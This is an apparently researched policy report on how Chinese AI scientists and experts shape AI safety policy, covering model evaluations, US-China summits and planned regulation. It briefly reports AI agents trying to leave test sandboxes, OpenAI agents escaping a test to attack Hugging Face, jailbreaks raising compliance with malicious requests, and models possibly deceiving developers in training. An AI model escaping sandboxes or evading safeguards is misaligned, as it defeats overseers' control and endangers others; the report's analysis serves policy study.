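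The best test of this access is a proposal that the party has not accepted. Zeng and Xue both supported an international statement calling for a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. At a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, Zeng said there was no scientific evidence of a practical way to keep superintelligence safe, according to a transcript published by Pekingnology. The party's newspapers have still carried this view. In January, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026) discussed superintelligence in People's Daily, where Peng Fei is a commentator. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed excerpts in English under a headline in favour of going slowly, with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's own.

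Zeng was therefore free to go beyond the positions the party had adopted. It may have helped that superintelligence then sounded like an American ambition, so Chinese companies had little to lose if he opposed it. That was less true by July, when Z.ai told its staff that it would work towards AI that improves itself. In November, ten months after Zeng's conversation in *People's Daily*, *Qiushi* accepted that such systems could threaten human survival, but it did not endorse the halt that Zeng and Xue had supported.

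## Who holds the technical knowledge that decisions depend on

In September 2026 Zeng Yi told readers of the Central Party School's newspaper that nobody should build or deploy superintelligence until people are sure they can control it. According to Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Zeng cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's trouble controlling their AI agents. His readers could have learned about those accidents from the news. A scientist has more influence over officials if he can tell them something they cannot learn elsewhere, and most of what outsiders do not know about Chinese models is known to people inside the companies.

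A monopoly on technical knowledge gives experts power because a leader who cannot check their claims or get a second opinion has to rely on them or decide without technical advice. Suppose only one laboratory can test whether a model helps people write attack software, and it tells a minister that the model does. He can ignore the warning, but he has no technical grounds for rejecting it. If a second laboratory can run the test and gets a less worrying result, he can pick the answer he prefers. The first laboratory then has to persuade him that its test was better, which he lacks the expertise to judge well.

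Even a monopoly on technical knowledge gives scientists influence only over the questions that knowledge can answer. China's weapons scientists could influence how long nuclear testing went on, but not whether China signed the test ban.

### How much of a monopoly the Pugwash scientists had

Many Pugwash scientists had worked on nuclear weapons. Joseph Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project during the Second World War, and Richard Garwin helped design the first hydrogen bomb. In the 1950s, few people outside the weapons programmes understood the physics well enough to contradict them.

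But governments also employed scientists and engineers who still worked in those programmes, and some of them gave the opposite advice. Physicists allied with American opponents of a test ban worked out how a country might cheat by muffling an explosion. Soviet leaders could consult the engineers building the interceptors around Moscow, or the officers who would operate them. A leader who disliked a Pugwash scientist's advice could easily find a qualified person who disagreed with it.

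Instruments could settle some disputes about nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which a treaty had banned. Trained experts from either country could check the reading. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that there is no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in AI before it happens. Researchers are trying to work out what goes on inside neural networks, but their methods are not yet good enough to convince the whole field. No group has settled knowledge about whether a future model will resist its makers.

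### Who knows what about Chinese models

The people who know most about a model usually work for the company that owns it. The table shows roughly who knows what in the Chinese case.

| | Company staff | Academic scientists | State-linked evaluators | Foreign testing institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How companies train models** | Nearly everything | What companies publish, unless they also work for one | Probably little more than academics | What companies publish |
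| **What internal tests show** | Everything, including results for unreleased models | Very little | What companies choose to share | Very little |
| **How to measure dangerous capabilities** | A lot, with the best access to models | A lot, with limited access | A lot, though much of their work concerns content and code | A lot, especially on cyberattacks |
| **What policy would reduce risk** | What a rule would cost and whether engineers could follow it | Law, governance and foreign experience | Technical standards | Foreign rules and testing methods |

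AI companies decide how much outsiders learn about how their models are trained. In July 2026, Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model (the numbers that determine how it responds), along with a technical report and key training infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). In November, by contrast, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max Preview without disclosing the model's size, its test scores or any plan to release its weights, according to OhmyNews's *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* (2026), a South Korean article. Three months earlier, Alibaba had promised to publish the weights of its previous flagship.

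Universities almost certainly lack the computing power to train comparable models and see for themselves. There is better evidence about companies' chips, and it suggests that even leading developers are short of them. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. The United States had recently tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese customers. A university department is unlikely to have better access to chips than Z.ai.

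Testing a finished model takes much less computing power than training it, though running a very large one is still expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would halve the number of chips.

Academics can avoid this cost by paying to use a model on someone else's servers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack would cost $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. A professor could afford many such attempts, but he would first need experts to build the simulated network. If he used the developer's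 own service, the company could also see what he was testing and cut him off.

Internal tests are much harder for outsiders to learn about because many Chinese labs withhold the details. Colville points out that Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. An official may therefore know about an incident that the professor advising him has never heard of.

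Companies also test one another's models. In September, Alibaba researchers compared the company's Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. They found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox, a closed test environment, to look for answers. Alibaba competes with Z.ai and had a reason to publish this, but it also reported that its own model had tried to leave.

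Among state-linked evaluators, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has one of the most regular testing programmes. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) that CAICT works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part. In July 2025 it released ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, with two rated high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable". For 2026 it invited companies to register their models for testing in June and July.

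CAICT knows which companies had problems, but most academics do not, because it anonymises most of the results it reports. The results that Ding describes mainly concern insecure code and harmful content. Singer and colleagues note that China's 2023 rules on generative AI similarly require companies to assess their models mainly for politically sensitive output. Regulators probably know much more about what a chatbot says about politics than about whether it could help someone attack a power station.

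Academics have a stronger position on policy. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, has described how experts shaped amendments to the 2023 rules. According to ChinAI, she also said that Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and that they depend mainly on lab researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government". Her knowledge is useful to officials, but they can also consult their own lawyers or copy a foreign law.

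### What an outside test can establish

The largest Chinese model that outsiders can download is Kimi K3.1 Pro. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that Moonshot released its full weights in November 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that the model scored 47 on an index of general ability run by the company Artificial Analysis, the best result for a Chinese model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Officials can use such scores to check a company's claims, but not to determine whether a model would help with an attack.

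Government testers looked at this question for the previous version, Kimi K3. Moonshot launched K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. In between, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

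The testers asked K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that the Chrome browser uses to run code from websites. It never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated company network that took 32 steps to capture completely, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

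K3 can therefore sometimes break through a weakly defended network by itself, once someone has given it a way in. How often it can do so is much less clear, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The network also had no defenders and had been deliberately built with a route for an attacker, so the result is weak evidence of K3's chances against a well-protected company. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only some of their cyber tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark.

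Moonshot released the weights four days later, as planned. It may have found the results reassuring, since K3 was well behind the strongest American models. But if the testers had found something alarming, they would have had four days to persuade Moonshot, which did not have to listen to them. A developer cannot recall a released model, so the most important decision is whether to release the weights, and a thorough test that needs the weights comes too late to influence it.

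CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights and tested the model on its own servers. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on two tests of science and mathematics. Z.ai had also claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI used an unpublished programming test, which Z.ai could not have trained the model on, and found GLM-5.2 well below the older Opus 4.6.

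CAISI also measured risks for which Z.ai had reported no results. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working exploit. It answered sensitive questions about biology more often than American models did.

These tests still left large gaps. CAISI measured how willing GLM-5.2 was to answer questions about biology and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. People who use the model through Z.ai's own service may get different results. Anyone with the weights can remove the model's refusals, so the tests show the least help an attacker could expect. Testers cannot learn from a finished model's weights what it did during training or what Z.ai's unreleased models can do.

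CAISI tested versions of some American models with part of their safeguards switched off, presumably with the developers' help. It tested GLM-5.2 using the publicly available weights. This is a reasonable way to test a released model, but it gives CAISI no access to the developer's next model.

Chinese officials also have reason to distrust American testers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency that includes CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Because the same announcement said that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models, an official in Beijing could easily dismiss both findings as propaganda.

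A Chinese laboratory with the model's weights can repeat a foreign technical test and check the result. Chinese scientists could then make foreign test results credible to officials who distrust the source, as Soviet academicians may have done for the American case against missile defence. They might also find mistakes. Foreign results depend partly on what the testers choose to measure. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, while on a set of cyber tasks AISI found it comparable to a leading model released five months earlier.

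### Whether scarce skills give researchers leverage

Experts can also have power over an employer who cannot replace them. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, argued that AI researchers in the United States and Europe had influenced companies partly because skilled staff were scarce. He combined the theory of epistemic communities with research on labour bargaining, in which each side's power depends on how much its refusal to agree would hurt the other.

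Belfield's best-known example is Project Maven, a Google contract with the US Department of Defense. In April 2018 about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. Belfield thought several conditions had favoured such employees. They were hard to replace, and some AI specialists with little industry experience earned between $300,000 and $500,000 a year. Google also depended on public goodwill, and some researchers were willing to leave. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people working in AI had quit a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers.

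Other conditions favoured the employers. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and many had signed agreements not to talk about their work. Universities were also training more people. Estimates of the number of AI specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, so even then it was unclear how scarce they were.

The argument applies much better to employees than to senior academics, because a company loses little if a professor it does not employ refuses to work for it. Belfield gives one example of academic leverage. In 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a research centre it had set up with an arms company. KAIST soon made clear that it would not work on autonomous weapons. But a university needs to collaborate with other academics much more than DeepSeek or Alibaba does.

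Andrew Yao may have more influence than most professors, because leading AI start-ups hire from the undergraduate programme in his institute at Tsinghua. He can affect what future engineers think about safety, though this would take years to reach the people who run the labs. He cannot decide where they work, and the more of them he trains, the easier each one is to replace. Professors who also work for a developer, as Tang Jie does at Z.ai, have far more direct leverage, but also more to lose if the company slows down.

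Belfield did not study China, where several of his conditions look worse for employees. Chinese workers cannot form independent unions. Google's staff attracted press coverage and public support, which would be difficult under party control of the media. Many Chinese labs have no whistleblower policy. An engineer can still object in private or quit, but if he then joins a rival, the industry still has the skills his old employer lost.

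The chip shortage could strengthen or weaken an engineer's leverage. Xinhua reported Moonshot's claim that its own computing architecture and training methods raised efficiency by 250 per cent, and people who can do that are especially valuable when chips are scarce. But a lab that cannot get enough chips may have less work for new researchers. Recent figures on pay, vacancies and resignations at Chinese labs would be a better guide than Belfield's, which are mostly from 2017 to 2019 and describe other countries.

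Stopping a company from doing something is also different from getting it to do something new. In an appendix, Belfield describes employees as veto players, people whose agreement a change requires. Google's staff could block a move into military work by refusing to do it. The IDAIS signatories want companies to start testing for dangers they may prefer to ignore, and refusing to work would not by itself set up that testing. Employees would have more leverage over a release if enough of the people preparing it refused to continue.

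### Whether the scientists need to know how to build models

Defenders of the signatories could reply that the signatories need a monopoly only on assessing risk. The chemists who warned about the ozone layer, for example, did not make refrigerators. Outsiders have also found problems in Chinese models. Researchers at Peking University discovered that a short phrase about paths in a tree (the mathematical structure) could make DeepSeek's R1 reason without stopping. Some signatories also work for organizations that evaluate models, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zeng's institute in Beijing, which seems to test Chinese models.

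The comparison is a good reply to the claim that only model builders can judge a model, but it has limits. An inspector can enter a building before anyone moves in, and the chemists could measure gases in the atmosphere without asking the manufacturers. But academics usually cannot examine an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. If a model started to deceive its developers during training, the evidence would be in the company's records.

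CAICT, foreign institutes, security companies and the developers themselves all test models, so the signatories are not the only ones who assess risk. This would matter less if the testers outside the company developing a model agreed, because an official who wanted a different answer could then get it only from that company, which hopes to release the model. Testers can realistically agree about skills such as hacking, because one laboratory can repeat another's test. They are much less likely to agree about loss of control, because no existing test can show an official whether Zeng is right to want limits now or Gao Wen is right to put development first.

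## Which openings for policy change have appeared, and who used them

An official who hears Zeng Yi ask for limits now and Gao Wen put development first can ignore both until something forces him to act. The political scientist John Kingdon built a theory of policymaking around such moments in a 1984 book about the American federal government. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, he divided the process into three separate streams. Problems compete for leaders' attention, people inside and outside government develop proposals, and politics affects what leaders are willing to take up. A policy window is a chance, often brief, to join the three. Kingdon called people who put time and energy into joining them policy entrepreneurs. They usually present a solution they already favour as the answer to a problem that worries leaders.

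Leaders rarely wait for experts to work out a solution. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can consider the options from scratch, so a proposal may have to exist before leaders want it. Most policy windows close without a major change. Kingdon was also explaining how an issue reaches the agenda, which can happen without leading to a rule that companies obey.

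### New leaders and old ideas

Jeffrey Checkel applied the idea to Soviet foreign policy in a 1997 book, *Ideas and International Political Change*. He found that early versions of Gorbachev's "New Thinking", a less hostile approach to the West, had appeared at a Moscow research institute in the 1960s. Soviet institutions kept those ideas from the leadership for two decades. In the 1980s, leaders faced a foreign policy crisis and wanted alternatives. Two of Gorbachev's main advisers had links to the institute. Checkel argued that once a window opens, experts' political skill and personal connections decide whose ideas leaders adopt.

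The Soviet Union's foreign policy crisis was not obviously deeper in 1985, though, than in 1968, when similar ideas failed to influence policy. The important difference may have been that Gorbachev was in charge rather than Brezhnev. The political scientist Janice Gross Stein argued that Gorbachev was open to new ideas because he lacked firm commitments on security, which let him learn from experts and from failure.

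Xi Jinping has been China's president since 2013, so the country has not had the kind of opening that Gorbachev's arrival created. On Stein's account, a long-serving leader could still be open to advice about a new technology if he had few fixed views on it. Xi has some, since he wants AI to develop quickly and remain controllable. But these aims don't determine when a developer should hold back a model, and experts might influence that decision.

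Three tests for a window follow from this work.

- **Problem:** senior officials say that something needs action.
- **Proposal:** experts have already written down something specific enough to adopt.
- **Affordability:** acting costs leaders less, at home and against foreign rivals, than they expect to gain.

Gorbachev could order a halt to nuclear testing, but Chinese officials who restrain an AI company may weaken it against its American competitors. The table applies the criteria to the main episodes since 2023.

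| Episode | Problem | Proposal | Affordability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | China risked missing a new set of international meetings | Foreign safety institutes to copy | High | CnAISDA |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Officials saw a success | Red lines and safety cases from IDAIS | Low for limits on companies | No new limits traceable to it |
| Claude Mythos Preview and the Beijing summit, spring 2026 | AI-enabled attacks | Several plans for narrow cooperation | High for talks | Agreement to hold a dialogue |
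| Hugging Face attack and the Washington summit, July to September 2026 | AI agents escaping a test | Incident reporting and contact points | High for an alert channel | Agreement on a channel |
| American calls to slow down, September 2026 | Loss of control, but also American motives | A slower pace of development | Low | No agreement to slow down |
| Shenzhen summit, November 2026 | Security risks and human control | Shared testing methods | High for general pledges | Talk of "joint guardrails" |
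| Planned AI law, autumn 2026 | Risks at every stage of an AI system's life | Testing before release | Uncertain | Still open |

### From Bletchley to DeepSeek

For Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu Ying, the most useful products of the Bletchley summit were the foreign safety institutes. The four could show officials a working example, so they did not have to design a new kind of body or convince anyone that it could exist.

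China took 15 months to launch its version, although policy windows are supposed to be brief. This one probably stayed open because the question of who would represent China came up again at each later meeting of the institutes. The Paris summit of February 2025 then provided a deadline.

Chinese scientists played a smaller role in the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Sheehan, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. Yao or Zeng could have discussed those risks with the Americans, but China wanted to talk about export controls. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that the meeting produced no concrete decisions or joint statement.

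Later in 2024 the two governments agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. The newsletter AI Safety in China credits the Geneva talks with this agreement, but Sheehan thinks the talks brought no meaningful progress. The agreement covered weapons that governments own and required no changes from AI companies.

Xi received DeepSeek's founder in early 2025, so an official who then proposed delaying the company's next model would have been obstructing a firm the leadership had just honoured. By that November, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, Beijing had adopted DeepSeek's cheaper models in a push for "algorithmic sovereignty". A government that relies on domestic models to avoid depending on foreign ones has a strategic reason not to slow domestic development.

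This account of R1's effect is an inference from what officials stood to lose, and no official is known to have dropped a planned rule because of R1. Officials kept talking about safety. CnAISDA started work the month after R1 appeared, and the Politburo's warning about AI followed in April. Neither step required DeepSeek to do anything, so R1 seems to have given officials more to lose by restraining AI developers, but not by talking about safety.

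R1 could also have strengthened the case for regulation. While the most capable models were all American, Chinese regulators could do little about them. Sheehan argued in May 2026 that Chinese models would probably soon have capabilities, and pose risks, comparable to those of American ones. If so, Chinese regulators would be able to address serious risks by regulating domestic models, though the success of those models also meant China had more to lose from regulation.

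### Proposals for the Beijing summit

Concern about AI had become more concrete by the time Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, partly because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model known for its hacking ability. In an essay published on the first day of the visit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, used Mythos as an example of how quickly general-purpose AI was advancing. It warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead an effective response.

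AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects this essay and other proposals Chinese experts published around the time of the visit. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Fu Ying's security centre at Tsinghua, thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic. She suggested exchanges on how to evaluate models, exercises on AI-related risks, common terminology and a way for governments to communicate about incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to bring other nuclear powers into the agreement on human control of nuclear weapons and turn it into detailed procedures with red lines acceptable to both sides.

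Cai Cuihong of Fudan University was warier of American aims. She supported exchanges on incidents, testing and red-teaming as long as they were reciprocal, but said China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US". She also warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict open models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

The two presidents agreed to start an official dialogue, but their governments described its purpose differently. In Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says it aims to stop "nonstate actors" from getting hold of powerful models. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman gave a purpose that could cover almost anything, saying the dialogue would help AI contribute to human civilisation and common welfare.

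Neither description included new duties for companies. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reproduces an interview in which Bessent said that American companies' cooperation with their government had all been voluntary and that he did not want to stifle innovation. China therefore had no binding American rule to match.

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, or by about 10 July, but the main exchange took place in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that it was held during consultations on economic and trade issues. Earlier that month, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, on the sidelines of a G20 meeting in North Carolina. The national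 expert committee on AI governance advises Yin's ministry, so Xue and Zeng had a possible route into that conversation, but they had no comparable route to the trade negotiators.

### From the Hugging Face attack to an alert channel

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July gave Chinese experts a real accident to cite. Party writers treated it partly as proof of American carelessness. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), published on 3 September, Xiao instead argued that it showed why countries need to cooperate when AI fails unexpectedly, and noted that an open Chinese model from Z.ai had helped to contain the agents. One government could mistake such a failure for a deliberate attack by the other and retaliate before it had the facts.

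Her main proposal was a modest one, for relevant agencies in each country to name emergency contact points, which might later grow into a permanent system for crises. She also wanted a technical working group to meet regularly and discuss pre-release testing, incident reporting and responsible release. For cyberattacks, she suggested voluntary "negative lists" of actions that both governments would consider unacceptable.

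About three weeks later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. The mechanism is the closest match between a Chinese expert's proposal and an official decision in 2026. Xiao had already suggested one in May, before the attack, so she had a proposal ready when the problem became urgent.

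The match is still weak evidence that she influenced the decision. Cai had also proposed incident reporting and crisis communication in May. Hotlines are a familiar tool for rival powers, and at the same summit the two governments agreed to strengthen communication between their armed forces. Officials could have extended that idea to AI without reading either expert. Details of the channel might help settle the question, for example if it used the agency contact points that Xiao described. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

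Xiao also observed that Beijing had not published an agenda for the talks and was letting Washington define them. Beijing may be looking for ideas, which would give experts an unusually good chance to influence its position. It may also be keeping its options open, or may not expect much from the talks.

### American calls to slow down

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. The heads of two leading American companies were now asking for something close to what IDAIS signatories had wanted for years. This could have helped Chinese scientists, because critics could no longer accuse them of worrying about a danger that successful developers dismissed.

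It also revived the suspicion behind Zhu Guangya's attack on the 1963 nuclear test ban, because a pause can look like a way for the leading country to keep its lead. If American developers are eight months ahead and developers in both countries stop for six months, the Americans will still be eight months ahead afterwards. If only the Americans stop and the Chinese keep their pace, the lead shrinks to two months. China would gain from that, so the suspicion makes sense only when Americans want China to slow down as well.

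Some Chinese commentators already saw American safety arguments this way. Before the Washington summit, Kimmel cited an opinion piece in Chinese state media that accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade (*How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*). Thorbecke wrote that Chinese officials publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering (*The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Not every official does, given what *Qiushi* published about human survival in November.

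American policy made the suspicion easier to believe. Xiao listed recent American measures and threats, including restrictions on Chinese robots, possible security reviews of Chinese models, and Bessent's suggestion of sanctions on Chinese AI companies after Moonshot released Kimi K3. On the Chinese side, a national database had reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba had banned its staff from using Claude. A Chinese scientist who repeated Amodei's advice in these months risked sounding like an advocate for a foreign competitor.

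Trump rejected a slowdown for the opposite reason. After the summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and complained that "they" wanted to stop American progress because the country was leading China. He put the lead at a year or more. With Trump unwilling to slow down, Xi had little reason to restrain Chinese companies, whatever his scientists advised.

### What the Shenzhen summit produced

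The November meeting initially looked more promising for exchanging technical knowledge. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The IDAIS signatories had asked for such tests in London that April, and Xiao had included them on her list in September. Sharing testing practices was the first item on the official agenda that could plausibly affect how a company releases a model.

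Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its official account, China's government said that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it "always under human control". Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Bessent added that the leaders did not want AI to be autonomous in major military actions. Neither China's account nor Trump's remark mentioned testing before release.

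The American record is even thinner. The White House had not yet published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared after the meeting. Trump made his remark at a press conference. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that he also promised there to stop American companies from building data centres abroad, and admitted he had not yet discussed this with his advisers. His comments that day are therefore a poor guide to settled policy, but they do mark a change of tone, because in September he had been reluctant to add guardrails.

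A more detailed agreement was also becoming politically harder. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in third countries. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump's party had just lost both houses of Congress, which left him less able to deliver on his promises. An adviser at the summit told the newspaper that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

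The table compares Chinese experts' main proposals with what the governments had announced by the start of December.

| Experts and date | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fu Ying, Yao, Xue and Zeng, 2024 | A Chinese counterpart to foreign safety institutes | CnAISDA, with no power over companies |
| Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, January 2026 | Resume official talks on AI | The presidents agreed in May |
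| IDAIS signatories, April 2026 | Test models before release and delay dangerous ones | Bessent expected an exchange on testing; no joint requirement |
| Sun, May 2026 | Detailed nuclear procedures and more countries in the agreement | No announced step on either |
| Cai, May 2026 | Reciprocal exchanges limited to serious risks, and a voice for developing countries | An alert channel; the talks remained bilateral |
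| Xiao, May and September 2026 | Incident communication, contact points, exercises and a technical working group | An alert channel; no announced exercises or working group |

In 2026, foreign policy experts were the main Chinese policy entrepreneurs in these talks, while AI scientists contributed mostly through work that others used. Xiao, Sun, Cai and Zhao study international relations, and none of them is among the Chinese signatories of the first four IDAIS statements. Xiao organised her proposals around the risk categories in the *International AI Safety Report*, which lists Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng among its authors. The think tank that warned about Mythos also cited the report. Xiao wrote that IDAIS and similar dialogues were already discussing many of the technical issues, and that the main obstacles were political.

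This division of labour has an advantage. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), participants in the American think tank's long-running unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua say the dialogue can explore issues before governments have fully developed their positions. People who know what diplomats can accept may turn a scientist's warning into something two presidents can sign. But they are likely to choose proposals that are easy to sign, and an alert channel is much easier to agree on than a rule about when a company may release a model.

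### Openings for diplomacy and for regulation

Bletchley and the 2026 summits created openings mainly for diplomacy. They let China's leaders appear responsible, reduce the chance of a dangerous misunderstanding and keep relations with Trump stable without upsetting a Chinese developer. That is why the governments took up the idea of a safety institute and an alert channel but left out anything that would delay a model.

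Diplomacy could still lead to regulation. If the two governments agreed on a way to test models for hacking ability, the CAC could decide to require Chinese companies to pass the test before release. Testing would also require enough access to unreleased models. By December the governments had not announced a testing agreement.

The best opening for company regulation is domestic. Thorbecke reports that Chinese officials recently announced plans for legislation covering AI's full life cycle. Such a law could cover training and internal testing as well as public services. This opening meets the problem test, since officials have also published a third edition of their safety framework that covers loss of control. Scientists have a proposal too, though a ministry could more easily put "test before release" into law than a red line on seeking power.

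Whether companies and officials would accept a proposal's burdens is the hardest part to judge. A company short of chips would probably accept two weeks of testing more easily than an open-ended delay that let a rival release first. The November chip controls make officials less likely to impose further burdens on developers, but the attack on Hugging Face gave them a reason to want control over AI agents. The security services can offer their own solution to the same problem, such as more monitoring. Officials could therefore use the opening scientists had waited for to adopt another group's proposal.

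### Whether anyone can recognise a window in time

A sceptic could object that people identify windows only after policy has changed. Now that CnAISDA exists, it is easy to find a problem, a proposal and a favourable political moment that preceded it. Scholars share this worry about Kingdon's model. DeLeo and colleagues cite a review of more than 300 articles, which found that researchers use the same terms without agreeing on what they mean.

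The objection applies most strongly to the test of whether officials could accept the drawbacks of acting. If they act, a researcher can say the drawbacks were acceptable, and if they don't, that the drawbacks were too great. The test is useful only with evidence independent of the outcome, such as new export controls, company lobbying or earlier statements about the need for speed. The judgement that R1 increased the drawbacks of restraint does not meet this standard, because it rests on a few meetings and officials' likely motives.

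Some openings, however, are predictable. Summits have dates, and governments usually announce major laws before they finish drafting them. Xiao expected official talks and published her plan before the Washington summit to influence them. Accidents are less predictable, but experts can prepare for them in general terms. Xiao and Cai, for example, proposed incident communication two months before the Hugging Face attack.

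The planned AI law allows a fairer test than any past episode. Before a draft appears, a researcher could record what the IDAIS signatories, the security services and the companies each want from it, and which demands conflict. If the draft then required tests that only the scientists had proposed, over the companies' objections, that would be good evidence that the scientists had used the opening. The next scheduled diplomatic opening was the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi were due to meet again. If the two governments named the agencies at each end of the alert channel, that would be a useful sign of progress there.

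## Whether scientists' positions show up in what Chinese companies do

Gorbachev could order a halt to nuclear tests, but a Chinese official who accepts a scientist's advice on AI still has to make companies follow it. Even if China's planned AI law required tests before a model's release, in words that Andrew Yao or Zeng Yi could have written, engineers at DeepSeek or Moonshot AI would still have to run the tests, and someone would have to hold back a model that failed.

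This extra step lowers the odds of success through the state, but it also gives scientists more people to persuade. As an invented example, suppose scientists have a 40 per cent chance of convincing an official, who then has a 50 per cent chance of getting a suitable rule issued, which companies have a 50 per cent chance of following properly. The state route then has a 10 per cent chance of success. If scientists also have an independent 10 per cent chance of convincing the company directly, the chance that at least one route works is 19 per cent. In practice the routes are not independent, since a company that fears losing to a rival will resist both regulators and scientists.

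### What the state requires of developers

The 2023 rules on generative AI require a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public to carry out a security assessment and register with the CAC. Companies take these duties seriously because they cannot legally launch an unregistered service. Experts can contribute while officials draft the rules and the technical standards behind them. To comply, companies give the regulator test results and make their chatbots refuse certain questions.

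However, these assessments mainly cover content, and the 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. A lab can train a model and let its engineers work with it for months before the rules apply. The IDAIS signatories who worry about self-improving AI would want to examine that period.

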